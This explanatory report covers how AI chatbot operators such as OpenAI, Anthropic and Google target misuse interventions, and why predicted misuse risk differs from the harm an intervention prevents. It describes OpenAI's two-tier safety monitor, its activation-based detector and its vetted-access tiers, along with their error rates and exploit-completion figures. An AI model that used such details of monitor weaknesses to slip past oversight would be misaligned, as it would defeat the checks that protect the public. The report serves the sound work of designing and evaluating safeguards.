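# Targeting chatbot safety interventions: predicted misuse risk, treatment effects and holdout experiments

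## How chatbot operators act on misuse scores

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor them for people who want help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or making a toxin. Much of this monitoring is automatic. Classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, scan requests and answers. An operator can use their output to calculate a misuse score, which estimates how likely an account or conversation is to involve harmful use.

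The operator then has to decide how to respond to users with high scores. It can warn them, add friction (a step, delay or check that makes an action harder without forbidding it), refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model, restrict the account or ban it. Each of these interventions will burden some people who have high scores but are doing nothing wrong.

The natural rule is to start with the highest misuse scores and treat those users most strictly, which makes sense if the people most likely to cause harm are also the people whom a warning or restriction would stop. That has to be tested, because a prediction of harm doesn't show whether an intervention would prevent it. Most of the evidence comes from marketing, medicine and education, where researchers have worked on the same problem for longer than chatbot companies have.

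### OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, has described how it handles misuse in cybersecurity, a field where misuse is hard for a classifier to identify. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. Identically worded requests could come from the code's owner, who wants to fix it, or from an intruder who wants to break in.

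OpenAI introduced the first version of its current system in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes the system's main parts as of autumn 2026. The safeguards around Astra are strict because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company labels Critical.

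OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and also runs a two-tier monitor. The first tier is a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. If it does, the conversation goes to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. For some riskier uses, another detector tracks patterns in Astra's internal activations while the model writes. When those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks it.

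Some requests get slower or weaker service instead of a refusal. In February, OpenAI was sending some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Users may not always have known. In a Hacker News thread, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber posted a log in which GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. This is a single unverified report, and the log doesn't include a reason for the switch.

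By June OpenAI was more open about the arrangement. On a help page titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, it told Codex users that an extra safety check might delay an answer, and that they could wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model. After a run of risky requests, the extra check could apply for a while to every request from the account, including those unrelated to hacking or biology. The July revision of the page still describes the delay but no longer mentions account-wide checks or the faster model. However, OpenAI's troubleshooting guide from November still lists a message telling users that their request was rerouted to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse.

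So far these are responses to single requests, or to a burst of them. OpenAI also keeps track of accounts. In the February version an account collected strikes, and experts reviewed the serious cases. Under the September rules, an account that passes a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then

- monitor the account more closely,
- move it to a stricter blocking configuration,
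- prompt the user to apply for vetted access,
- cut off the most advanced cyber or biological capabilities, or
- suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more conservative refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. This is the clearest example of a score determining how a person is treated. Under this boundary, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests (those with both defensive and offensive uses) that it would accept from anyone else. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question because of earlier activity on their accounts.

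OpenAI does not publish its thresholds. It refers to a variety of signals but has not said that it combines them into a single number for each account. "Misuse score" is therefore a simplification, but a fair one, because any rule that sorts accounts into higher and lower risk has to rank them.

The rules differ slightly for the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic passes the threshold for suspicious activity may temporarily lose access to the model. The page refers to a seven-day period, and customers who need access sooner have to contact support. If a customer attaches a separate identifier to each end user, OpenAI can cut off only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, including users who did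 nothing unusual.

### Identity checks that lower refusals

A security professional who repeatedly triggers these safeguards can apply for vetted access under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Individual applicants need a paid plan and a hardware security key, and must pass an identity check. The programme has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity.

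Vetted users can get much more help than ordinary users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request, for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, at two levels of access. An ordinary user gets either a notice that the chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk or an offer of safer help, while a vetted user gets the exploit code with instructions.

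OpenAI has also measured the gap on sets of test tasks. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of the tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 90% with Daybreak Blue. For Astra, the figures were 2.4% and 92%. Blue members can no longer expect the Astra result, because by mid-November OpenAI was keeping standard safeguards on Astra for them and reserving reduced refusals on that model for Red. It was pointing Blue members to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna instead.

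The lower tier, Blue, barely increases how often the model completes more aggressive requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing authentication. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

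Verification removes friction for people the operator has reason to trust and leaves it in place for everyone else, including defenders who have not applied or did not qualify. Verified users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. In the November guide, OpenAI apologises for a technical fault in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual Blue members and ask them to apply again.

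### Legitimate users caught by the monitors

OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards catch some legitimate users. It calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and says the API checks may flag legitimate security work while it is still calibrating them, though it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, not only OpenAI's.

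The most useful figures on errors are from February and come from OpenAI's test of its safety reasoner on prompts that experts had labelled by hand. The reasoner caught 77.8% of the prompts that were harmful or high-risk (recall), but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in those categories (precision). On the model's responses, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%, so roughly three in four flagged responses were false alarms.

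These figures may not hold for ordinary traffic. OpenAI built the test from hard cases, including borderline ones and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, and tuned the monitor to catch more harmful requests, accepting more false alarms. Ordinary traffic contains far more plainly innocent requests, which are easier to classify, but also far fewer harmful ones, which lowers precision. It is hard to guess which effect is larger. The September card does not update the February precision figure for cybersecurity.

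In a newer test of biology safeguards, SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, checked whether they refuse dangerous requests and allow harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer of the benign requests, 95.3% against 99%. Operators accept this kind of increase in wrongly refused requests when they tighten a filter.

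Users have complained about false alarms on OpenAI's forum, although nobody outside the company can check their claims. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* describes a warning that arrived after routine work on web pages. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another developer objects that the warning did not identify the prompt that triggered it. If that is right, the omission raises a question of fairness and also leaves users little chance of changing the behaviour that led to the warning.

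False alarms can also delay the discovery of real attackers, because reviewers have more innocent cases to go through. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of its February system, along with the possibility that banned users return under new identities. Harm that moves to another account or service instead of stopping is called displacement.

### Anthropic and Google

Other companies have published broadly similar measures in less detail. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described classifiers that run alongside conversations and can steer or stop a response. It said that accounts with a pattern of violations can receive a warning or, in severe cases, permanently lose access. Anthropic's help pages have also described more sensitive filters that it applies to repeat violators and lifts after a period with few or no violations. These filters resemble OpenAI's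 conservative boundary for higher-risk accounts.

Under Google's rules for developers who use its Gemini models, as they stood in 2025, Google first contacts the developer, then may limit access, then suspend it, and closes the account only as a last resort. As at OpenAI, signs of misuse lead to stricter treatment of the account. The details at both companies may well have changed since.

### One user, two outcomes

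Lena, a hypothetical user, writes software and has had her chatbot account for a month. Last week she asked for help with a dozen exploits, and her misuse score is high. The operator is considering whether to send her a warning, and needs a way to tell whether such interventions work.

Let Y = 1 if Lena causes harm over the next month and Y = 0 if she does not. Before the operator decides whether to warn her, there are two possible results, which statisticians call potential outcomes: Y(0) if she gets no warning and Y(1) if she gets one. If Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, the warning prevents harm. If both are 0, perhaps because Lena tests her employer's network for a living, the warning only annoys her. If both are 1, she causes harm anyway. If Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, the warning backfires.

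The operator will see only one of the two outcomes, with a warning or without one. If it warns Lena and she has a quiet month, the warning looks like a success, but the professional tester would have had a quiet month anyway. Leaving her alone this month and warning her the next does not solve the problem, because by then her history, and perhaps her plans, will have changed.

Nobody can observe the effect of an intervention on one person, so it is more practical to look at averages over similar people. X stands for everything the operator knows about a user, such as account age, recent flags and whether she has verified her identity. Two quantities then matter.

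- Baseline risk is the probability of harm without the intervention, E[Y(0) given X], where E stands for the average over users with features X.
- Harm reduction is the fall in that probability which the intervention causes, E[Y(0) − Y(1) given X]. Positive numbers are good.

Suppose that 8% of users like Lena would cause harm if left alone, and 5% would do so after a warning. Their baseline risk is 8%, and the harm reduction is 3 percentage points. Warning a thousand of them would mean about 30 fewer harmful users. A misuse score is at best an estimate of the 8%. (Often it is not quite that either, since operators train their classifiers on data from users who were already facing refusals and warnings.)

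Marketers and statisticians call the change an intervention causes its "uplift", which here means the same as harm reduction. AI safety researchers normally use the word for the extra ability a model gives a wrongdoer, as OpenAI does when it assesses biological threats. From here on, this report uses only the first meaning.

### Why random assignment helps

An operator can get a badly wrong estimate of the 3 points if it uses its own records to compare users it warned with users it did not. Suppose it warned everyone like Lena and nobody with a low score, and 1% of the low scorers caused harm. In the records, 5% of the warned users and 1% of the unwarned ones would have caused harm, so warnings would seem to increase harm.

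The algebra shows where the error comes from. Let W = 1 for users who got the warning and W = 0 for those who did not. The difference in harm between the unwarned and the warned splits into two parts:

E[Y given W = 0] − E[Y given W = 1] = E[Y(0) − Y(1) given W = 1] + (E[Y(0) given W = 0] − E[Y(0) given W = 1])

The first part is the true average effect on the people who got the warning, 3 points in the example. The part in brackets is the difference in baseline risk between the two groups, 1% minus 8%, or −7 points. They add up to −4 points, the apparent effect in the records. The better the score identifies dangerous users, the larger this distortion becomes.

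Random assignment removes the term in brackets on average. The operator takes the users who are due for a warning and randomly withholds it from some of them, who form a holdout group. The two groups then have the same baseline risk apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow, so the difference in harm rates estimates the average harm reduction. With enough users, the operator can repeat the comparison within smaller groups, such as new accounts or verified professionals, to see whether the warning reduces harm more in some than in others. The operator still can't learn how the warning affected an individual user such as Lena.

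One condition for a valid holdout experiment is that treating one user doesn't change another's outcome. If a user responds to a warning by opening a second account, and that account is assigned to the holdout group, any harm they do with it is counted in the holdout group instead of the warned group.

No chatbot provider is known to have published a randomized estimate of how much a misuse intervention reduces harm. OpenAI's recall and precision figures measure how well the monitor classifies text. Its completion rates for Daybreak measure what a model will produce on test tasks at each level of access. Those tests compare model settings and involve no users, so they don't measure what people would do after even a perfect block on a dangerous answer, such as give up, rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

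Without such estimates, operators practise risk targeting, which means giving the intervention to the users with the highest predicted risk. The alternative is effect targeting, which means giving it to the users with the largest estimated harm reduction. The operator knows from Lena's score that she may well cause harm, but not how much of that harm a warning would prevent, or whether the same warning would prevent more harm if it went to a user with a lower score.

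## Why the riskiest users may not be the ones an intervention changes

A warning can only prevent harm that would otherwise have happened, so the harm reduction in a group of users can't be larger than the group's baseline risk. It helps to write one as a fraction of the other:

harm reduction = baseline risk × share of that risk the intervention removes

For users like Lena, the intervention removes 37.5% of the 8% risk of harm, a reduction of 3 percentage points (8% × 37.5%). Medical researchers call the 37.5% share a relative risk reduction and the 3-point drop an absolute risk reduction.

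A misuse score estimates a user's baseline risk but not the share of that risk an intervention would remove. Whether targeting by risk picks the users whose risk would fall most therefore depends on how that share changes as baseline risk rises.

### When the riskiest users are the right ones

If a warning cuts everyone's risk by the same percentage, harm reduction is proportional to risk, so ranking users by risk also ranks them by how much the warning reduces harm. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical treatment that cuts every patient's risk by 25%. Risk falls from 4% to 3% for three quarters of the patients and from 20% to 15% for the rest, a reduction five times as large.

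Some medical researchers predict a treatment's benefit by assuming that it reduces risk by the same share at every level of risk. The review *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* describes a study of rosuvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in which researchers multiplied each patient's predicted risk by the average relative reduction from a trial to estimate how much the drug would lower that patient's risk. A chatbot operator could do the same with a misuse score and the average relative reduction from a holdout experiment, if it was willing to make the same assumption.

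The ranking also holds if the share of risk that a warning removes is positive and rises with risk, because both factors then increase together. It can hold even if the share falls. A user with four times the risk of another is still the better one to warn, unless the share for the riskier user is less than a quarter of the share for the other. Between an account at 0.1% and one at 10%, the share would have to be more than 100 times smaller for the riskier account to reverse the order. However, operators who can give only a few warnings will choose among accounts near the top of the list, where the risks may be much closer together. Between an account at 8% and one at 10%, the order reverses if the share is just over a fifth smaller for the riskier account.

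Medical trials offer some evidence on how the share varies with risk. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed analyses that grouped trial patients by predicted risk, and found 23 in which the treatment reportedly helped some groups more than others. In 13 of these, only the absolute benefit varied, as it would if the share were roughly constant. In five, the share was larger for patients at higher risk. In three others, only patients in the middle of the risk range had a relative benefit, and in the remaining two, only those at the bottom did.

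Risk was therefore a good guide in most of these analyses, but I wouldn't expect this to hold as well for misuse. Patients don't usually try to defeat their treatment, whereas someone planning to break into a network may see a warning as an obstacle to get around.

### An invented example with four bands

Suppose an operator sorts 40,000 accounts by misuse score into four bands of 10,000, and the score gives each band's true baseline risk. All the numbers here are invented.

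| Band | Risk without a warning | Risk with a warning | Share removed | Harmful accounts prevented by warning the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2.5% | 200 |
| B | 40% | 28% | 30% | 1,200 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 50% | 500 |
| D | 1% | 0.9% | 10% | 10 |

Band A might consist mostly of people who have already decided on an attack and don't care about a warning, while Band B might contain more people who are experimenting and don't want to lose their accounts.

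An operator targeting by risk warns the bands in the order A, B, C, D, while one targeting by effect warns them in the order B, C, A, D. How much this difference matters depends on how many warnings the operator can send.

| Warnings sent | Prevented by risk targeting | Prevented by effect targeting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 300 |
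| 30,000 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0 |

The two policies' results can differ only because of users whom one policy warns and the other doesn't. With 10,000 warnings, one policy warns band A and the other warns band B. With 20,000, both warn band B, and they differ only in whether they also warn band A or band C (200 against 500). With 30,000, both warn all three bands, so the order no longer matters. If warnings were free and harmless, the operator could warn everybody and would not need a ranking.

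This is an excellent score by the usual standards for classifiers. Without warnings, 13,100 of the accounts would cause harm, and 8,000 of those are in the top band. But sending the first 10,000 warnings to randomly chosen accounts would stop about 478 accounts from causing harm on average, more than twice as many as sending them to the top band.

Ranking by the share alone would also be a mistake. The share is largest in band C, but band C has less harm to prevent, so warning it first would give up 700 of the 1,200 available from band B.

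The operator should probably look for a stronger intervention for band A, because 7,800 of its accounts would still cause harm after a warning. A restriction or a ban might prevent a much larger share of the harm. Harm reduction depends on the intervention, so a ranking for warnings may not be right for bans. The example also counts every harmful account equally. If the harm prevented in band A were more than six times as serious as the harm prevented in band B, the first 10,000 warnings should go to band A instead.

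### A warning that shifts the log-odds

I picked the numbers in the four bands to make the gap large. A model of how people respond to a warning gives a better idea of when to expect a large gap.

Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, start from a standard economic model of choice, in which a person acts when their inclination to act is above zero. They mostly consider interventions that raise this inclination, such as advertising, whereas a misuse warning is meant to lower it. Let U be a user's inclination to do something harmful. Without a warning, the user causes harm if U is above 0. A warning lowers U by a fixed amount d, so it stops the users whose U is between 0 and d. Users whose U is below 0 were not going to cause harm, and users whose U is above d cause harm despite the warning.

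The operator can't see U. It knows only the features X, and users with the same X will differ in their inclinations. Suppose that these inclinations follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one, with its centre at z. The baseline risk is then

r₀ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and z is the log-odds of harm, ln(r₀ / (1 − r₀)). Log-odds are zero at a risk of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. A warning moves the log-odds from z to z − d, which gives a lower risk, r₁. The harm reduction is r₀ − r₁.

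To find where it peaks, take the derivative with respect to z. The slope of the logistic curve at a risk r is r(1 − r), so the derivative of the harm reduction is

r₀(1 − r₀) − r₁(1 − r₁) = (r₀ − r₁)(1 − r₀ − r₁)

A warning that works makes r₀ − r₁ positive, so the sign depends on the second bracket. Harm reduction rises with risk while r₀ + r₁ is below 1 and falls once the sum is above 1. At the peak, the sum is 1, so the two risks are equally far from 50%, on opposite sides. Their log-odds are therefore equal and opposite, so z = −(z − d), which gives z = d/2.

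For d = 0.5, the effect peaks at log-odds of 0.25, a baseline risk of about 56%. A warning lowers those users' risk to about 44%. The table shows the same warning's effect at other levels of risk.

| Baseline risk | Harm reduction, in percentage points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 39% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 37% |
| 40% | 11.2 | 28% |
| 56% | 12.4 | 22% |
| 80% | 9.2 | 11% |
| 95% | 3.0 | 3% |

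The share falls all the way down the table. At first it falls more slowly than baseline risk grows, so harm reduction keeps increasing. Past 56%, the share falls too quickly for the growth in baseline risk to make up for it, and harm reduction shrinks.

For any warning that works, d is positive, so d/2 is positive and the peak is above 50% risk. If every account has a baseline risk below 50%, then under this model risk targeting ranks them correctly, however strong the warning is. This favors risk targeting, because most chatbot users are presumably far below 50%. Fernández-Loría and Loría note that the conclusion also holds for other symmetric curves with a single peak, as long as a change in X only moves the curve left or right.

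Even if some accounts are past the peak, ranking by risk can still select the right accounts when the budget is large enough. Suppose d is 0.5 and the riskiest account is at 80%. A warning then reduces harm by at least 9.2 points for every account between 29% and 80%, and by less for every account below 29%. An operator that can warn everyone above 29%, or above any lower cutoff, will therefore warn the right group, even though it ranks the accounts within that group in the wrong order.

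Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, derived the same curve for drugs by combining a logistic model of risk with a model of how the body responds to a dose. In their version, patients at moderate risk benefit most, and at low risk the benefit is close to proportional to risk. They present this as a hypothesis and say that testing it would take trials with more high-risk patients than usual. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, modeled the effect of financial aid reminders on students as a constant shift in log-odds, which worked well for choosing whom to remind. Whether a misuse warning acts this way is an open question.

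### When responsiveness falls with risk

The model assumes that d is the same for everyone, but it differs across the four bands. The warning shifts the log-odds by about 0.75 in band C and 0.54 in band B, but by only 0.12 in band A. If the shift were 0.5 in every band, warning band A would prevent about 919 harmful accounts instead of 200, and warning band B would prevent about 1,121. Targeting by risk would then prevent only about 200 fewer harmful accounts than targeting by effect with the first 10,000 warnings, and just as many with 20,000. Most of the gap in the example therefore arises because band A responds so weakly to the warning, and little of it comes from the shape of the curve.

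This problem also occurs when the base rate is low. For example, an account at 2% risk with d = 0.5 and another at 6% with d = 0.1 are both far below the peak. Warning the first lowers its risk by about 0.8 points and warning the second by about 0.5, so the first is the better one to warn even though its risk is a third of the second's.

I think the main thing an operator needs to find out is whether the users with the highest predicted risk are also the ones an intervention changes most. Fernández-Loría and Loría explain why the answer may differ between advertising and customer retention. In advertising, the people most interested in a product are often also the ones an advert sways most, so ranking people by predicted interest gives roughly the same order as ranking them by the advert's effect. Customer retention is harder because a discount or loyalty reward may appeal most to customers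 who were already inclined to stay, in which case the people most likely to leave respond least.

Misuse looks more like retention, because the operator is trying to prevent something that most users wouldn't do anyway, and a reminder of the rules probably has the most effect on people who care about rules. This is only an analogy, and it could fail. Some high scorers may be curious beginners who don't know anyone is watching, and a warning might affect them a great deal.

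### Persuadable, unmoved, safe anyway or provoked

In marketing, predicting these differences is called uplift modelling. Nicholas Radcliffe and Patrick Surry became interested in the problem around 1996, while consulting and building software for marketing. As they recall in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (2011), companies were measuring their campaigns by the extra sales they caused, but choosing the recipients with models that didn't predict extra sales. The two published an alternative in 1999 as "differential response modelling" and later renamed it uplift modelling. REF's *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting*, a case study of the research's impact, also credits colleagues at Quadstone, a company that grew out of the University of Edinburgh.

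Radcliffe's consultancy, Stochastic Solutions, sorts customers into four types by what they would do with and without the marketing. These types correspond to the four pairs of outcomes that were possible for Lena. In the consultancy's *Generating Incremental Sales* (2007), the outcome is a purchase. Its *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007) applies the types to customers who may leave a mobile phone company, which is closer to misuse because the company wants to prevent the outcome.

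| Type | Marketers' name | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | Persuadable | Harm | No harm |
| Unmoved | Lost cause | Harm | Harm |
| Safe anyway | Sure thing | No harm | No harm |
| Provoked | Sleeping dog | No harm | Harm |

A persuadable user might be a teenager who is trying out an attack on a school network and stops on learning that the chatbot's operator has noticed. An intervention doesn't stop a determined criminal who switches to another tool, and a professional tester would do no harm without it. The provoked type is harder to picture, but the mobile phone case gives an example. A call meant to keep an unhappy customer can prompt them to leave, or remind them that their contract is ending. At one American mobile operator, 10% of the customers it contacted left, compared with 9% of those it didn't contact. A misuse warning could conceivably provoke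 a user in a similar way, by annoying them or by confirming that an idle question was close to something dangerous.

Simple sums show what a misuse score misses. Within any group of users,

- baseline risk = persuadable + unmoved
- risk with a warning = unmoved + provoked
- harm reduction = persuadable − provoked

where each word stands for the fraction of the group that belongs to the type. The score adds the persuadable users to the unmoved ones, and can't tell a group full of one from a group full of the other. A score that predicts harm among users who have already had a warning is worse still, since it leaves out the persuadable users and counts the provoked ones.

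An experiment can measure the difference between the shares of persuadable and provoked users, but not either share. In band B, where a warning reduces the risk from 40% to 28%, 12% of users may be persuadable and none provoked. The same figures would result if 20% were persuadable and 8% provoked, or from any other shares 12 points apart, up to 40% and 28%. Because no individual's type can be observed either, Stochastic Solutions also offers a "soft" version of the scheme, which places people by their probabilities of acting with and without the intervention. A persuadable user is then someone whose risk falls a good deal after a warning, and most users will lie somewhere between the types.

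### Size, order and threshold

A misuse score can be a poor measure of harm reduction and still lead to good decisions. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, separate three things that a score might get right about an effect:

- its size, so that a predicted reduction of 3 points is close to the true one,
- its order, so that users with higher scores have larger reductions, and
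- the side of a threshold on which it falls, so that the operator treats the users whose reduction is large enough and leaves out the others.

In the four bands, the misuse score doesn't measure how much a warning reduces risk. Band A's score is 80%, but a warning lowers its risk by only 2 points, less than in bands B and C, which have lower scores. But suppose the operator thinks a warning is worth sending if it prevents at least one harmful account per hundred warnings, a reduction of 1 point. Only bands A, B and C meet that threshold, so a rule that warns every account with a baseline risk above 5% makes the right decision for all 40,000 accounts.

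The operator can use the correct order to choose the right group for any fixed number of warnings, but not to decide when to stop. Kent and colleagues show this by adding a side effect to their hypothetical treatment, which still removes 25% of every patient's risk but now seriously harms one patient in a hundred over five years. Patients who start at 30% end up at 23.5%. At 4% the benefit and the side effect cancel out, and patients who start at 2% end up worse off, at 2.5%. Ranking by risk is still right because riskier patients gain more, but a doctor who treats everyone on the list will do more harm than good to patients below 4%. A warning that provoked one user in a hundred at every level of risk would create the same problem.

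A model can estimate effect sizes almost correctly and still rank users in the wrong order or put them on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the true reductions for two users are 3.1 and 2.9 points, and a model estimates 2.9 and 3.1. Each estimate is off by only 0.2, but the order is wrong, and with a threshold of 3 points both users are on the wrong side. These mistakes do little harm because the two effects are so similar. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' measure of threshold accuracy accounts for this by weighting each wrong decision by the distance between the true effect and the threshold.

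To compare ways of ordering the accounts, they average the results over every possible budget. In the four bands, with budgets from zero to all 40,000 accounts, risk targeting prevents an average of 1,114 harmful accounts, compared with 1,439 for effect targeting and 955 for a random order. By this measure, risk targeting is better than a random order, even though it does worse with the first 10,000 warnings.

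The operator's decision determines how much it needs to know about an intervention's effects. If it sends a fixed number of warnings each month, it only has to identify the group of users for whom warnings would prevent the most harm. If the number changes with the budget or with the time reviewers have, it has to rank users by how much harm a warning would prevent. If intervening does more damage for some users than for others, it also has to estimate the size of each effect. Suspending a hospital's security team may do far more damage than suspending a new free account, and the operator can't weigh that damage against the harm prevented without estimating both.

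## What misuse labels measure and what existing safeguards hide

In the examples so far, the operator knew each group's baseline risk. In practice, it has to estimate that risk from the logs of a service that was already refusing requests, warning users and banning accounts. Those logs record the harm that happened with the safeguards in place, which may be far less than would have happened without them.

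Once an account is banned, nobody finds out what its owner would have done with it next. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this kind of gap with bail hearings. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, and the people judges release are not a random sample of defendants.

A refusal or warning leaves the user in the data but may change what they do. If a refusal prevents an attack, the log contains a dangerous request followed by no harm, and a model trained on that log will rate similar requests as safe. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this an intervention effect and list it separately from selective labels. It is easier to overlook than selective labels because no user's outcome is missing.

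### A dangerous group that looks safe

Suppose 10,000 accounts ask for working exploits and another 10,000 ask general questions about hacking. Without safeguards, 20% of the exploit group and 5% of the general group would cause harm. Restricting an account removes 90% of its risk, but restrictions also burden legitimate users, so the operator is willing to restrict only one group. (These numbers are invented.)

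| Policy | Harm rate, exploit group | Harm rate, general group | Harmful accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 20% | 5% | 2,500 |
| Restrict the exploit group | 2% | 5% | 700 |
| Restrict the general group | 20% | 0.5% | 2,050 |

The operator restricts the exploit group, and the number of harmful accounts falls from 2,500 to 700. A year later, the operator trains a new score on that year's logs. The harm rate is now 2% in the exploit group and 5% in the general group, so the new score ranks the general group as more dangerous. If the operator moves the restriction to the general group, the number of harmful accounts nearly triples.

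The following year's logs would reverse the ranking again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated retraining can leave a score alternating between two values indefinitely, even if every version fits its own data perfectly. Under other conditions the score settles, but at a value that includes the effect of people acting on the score. They compare the problem to flu vaccination. After a successful campaign, flu looks like a small risk, which could suggest that people no longer need the vaccine.

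The ranking reverses in this example because the restriction removes so much of the risk. If it removed only 10%, the exploit group would still have a harm rate of 18% and rank highest. Logs are therefore most misleading about the users whom existing safeguards affect most.

A similar problem arose with a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. As van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) explain in *The risks of risk assessment*, the model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. They would probably have done worse at home than the model predicted.

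Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, measured the problem on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The researchers trained one model on all the calls to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. They trained another only on calls that staff had not investigated, to estimate the risk of another report without an investigation.

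The model trained on all the calls looked better when tested in the usual way, against the recorded outcomes. But if staff had used it to choose half the calls for investigation, they would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which social workers later placed a child outside the home, compared with 27% for the other model. Placement is an imperfect test because social workers also make that decision, but the comparison suggests that a conventional accuracy check can make the worse model look better.

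### Four meanings of risk

A misuse score could accurately predict any one of several things. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) separates four kinds of risk, using a simple model of Dutch dialysis patients, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. The table gives the paper's ten-year estimate of each risk for a 50-year-old, with a chatbot equivalent.

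| Risk | Dialysis patient | Chatbot account |
|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 59–62% die if nobody gets a transplant | Harm if the operator never intervenes |
| Under current practice | 43% die | Harm with today's safeguards |
| Before treatment | 34% die before getting a transplant | Harm before the first intervention |
| Event or treatment | 95% die or get a transplant | Harm or an intervention, whichever comes first |

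Baseline risk is the risk of misuse without treatment. A score trained on ordinary logs instead predicts risk under current practice, with existing safeguards in place. If the operator also counts past bans as proof of misuse, the score predicts a mixture of users' behavior and the operator's enforcement decisions.

Training only on users who received no intervention doesn't solve this, because they differ from the users who did. Van Geloven and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an example from a New Zealand heart disease model, which predicts that one woman's five-year risk is 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. As with the warnings that seemed to increase harm, the likely reason is that people who take the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. A model trained only on people who don't take it would also put her risk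 at about 8%, and she would be wrong to stop taking it on that basis.

A chatbot operator can store the inputs that its automated safeguard acts on, whereas doctors act on things they never write down. But if the safeguard refuses every request above a risk threshold, the operator has no untreated cases above it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail in this situation, even if the records include everything that influenced the decision. Many of these corrections give extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones, but the safeguard may leave no such cases.

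Bail data don't show how defendants who were held would have behaved if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this gap by using differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would hold, which reveals how those defendants behave. A single classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't vary in this way, although human reviewers might.

The operator could also use a range for baseline risk instead of a single estimate. In the example, the exploit group's baseline risk could be anything from 2% to 100%, assuming restrictions never cause harm. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) trains a model against the worst case within such a range. In the paper's lending experiments, this did almost as well as training with every outcome known. However, the method needs a reasonably narrow range, and an operator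 that has always refused a type of request has little basis for choosing one.

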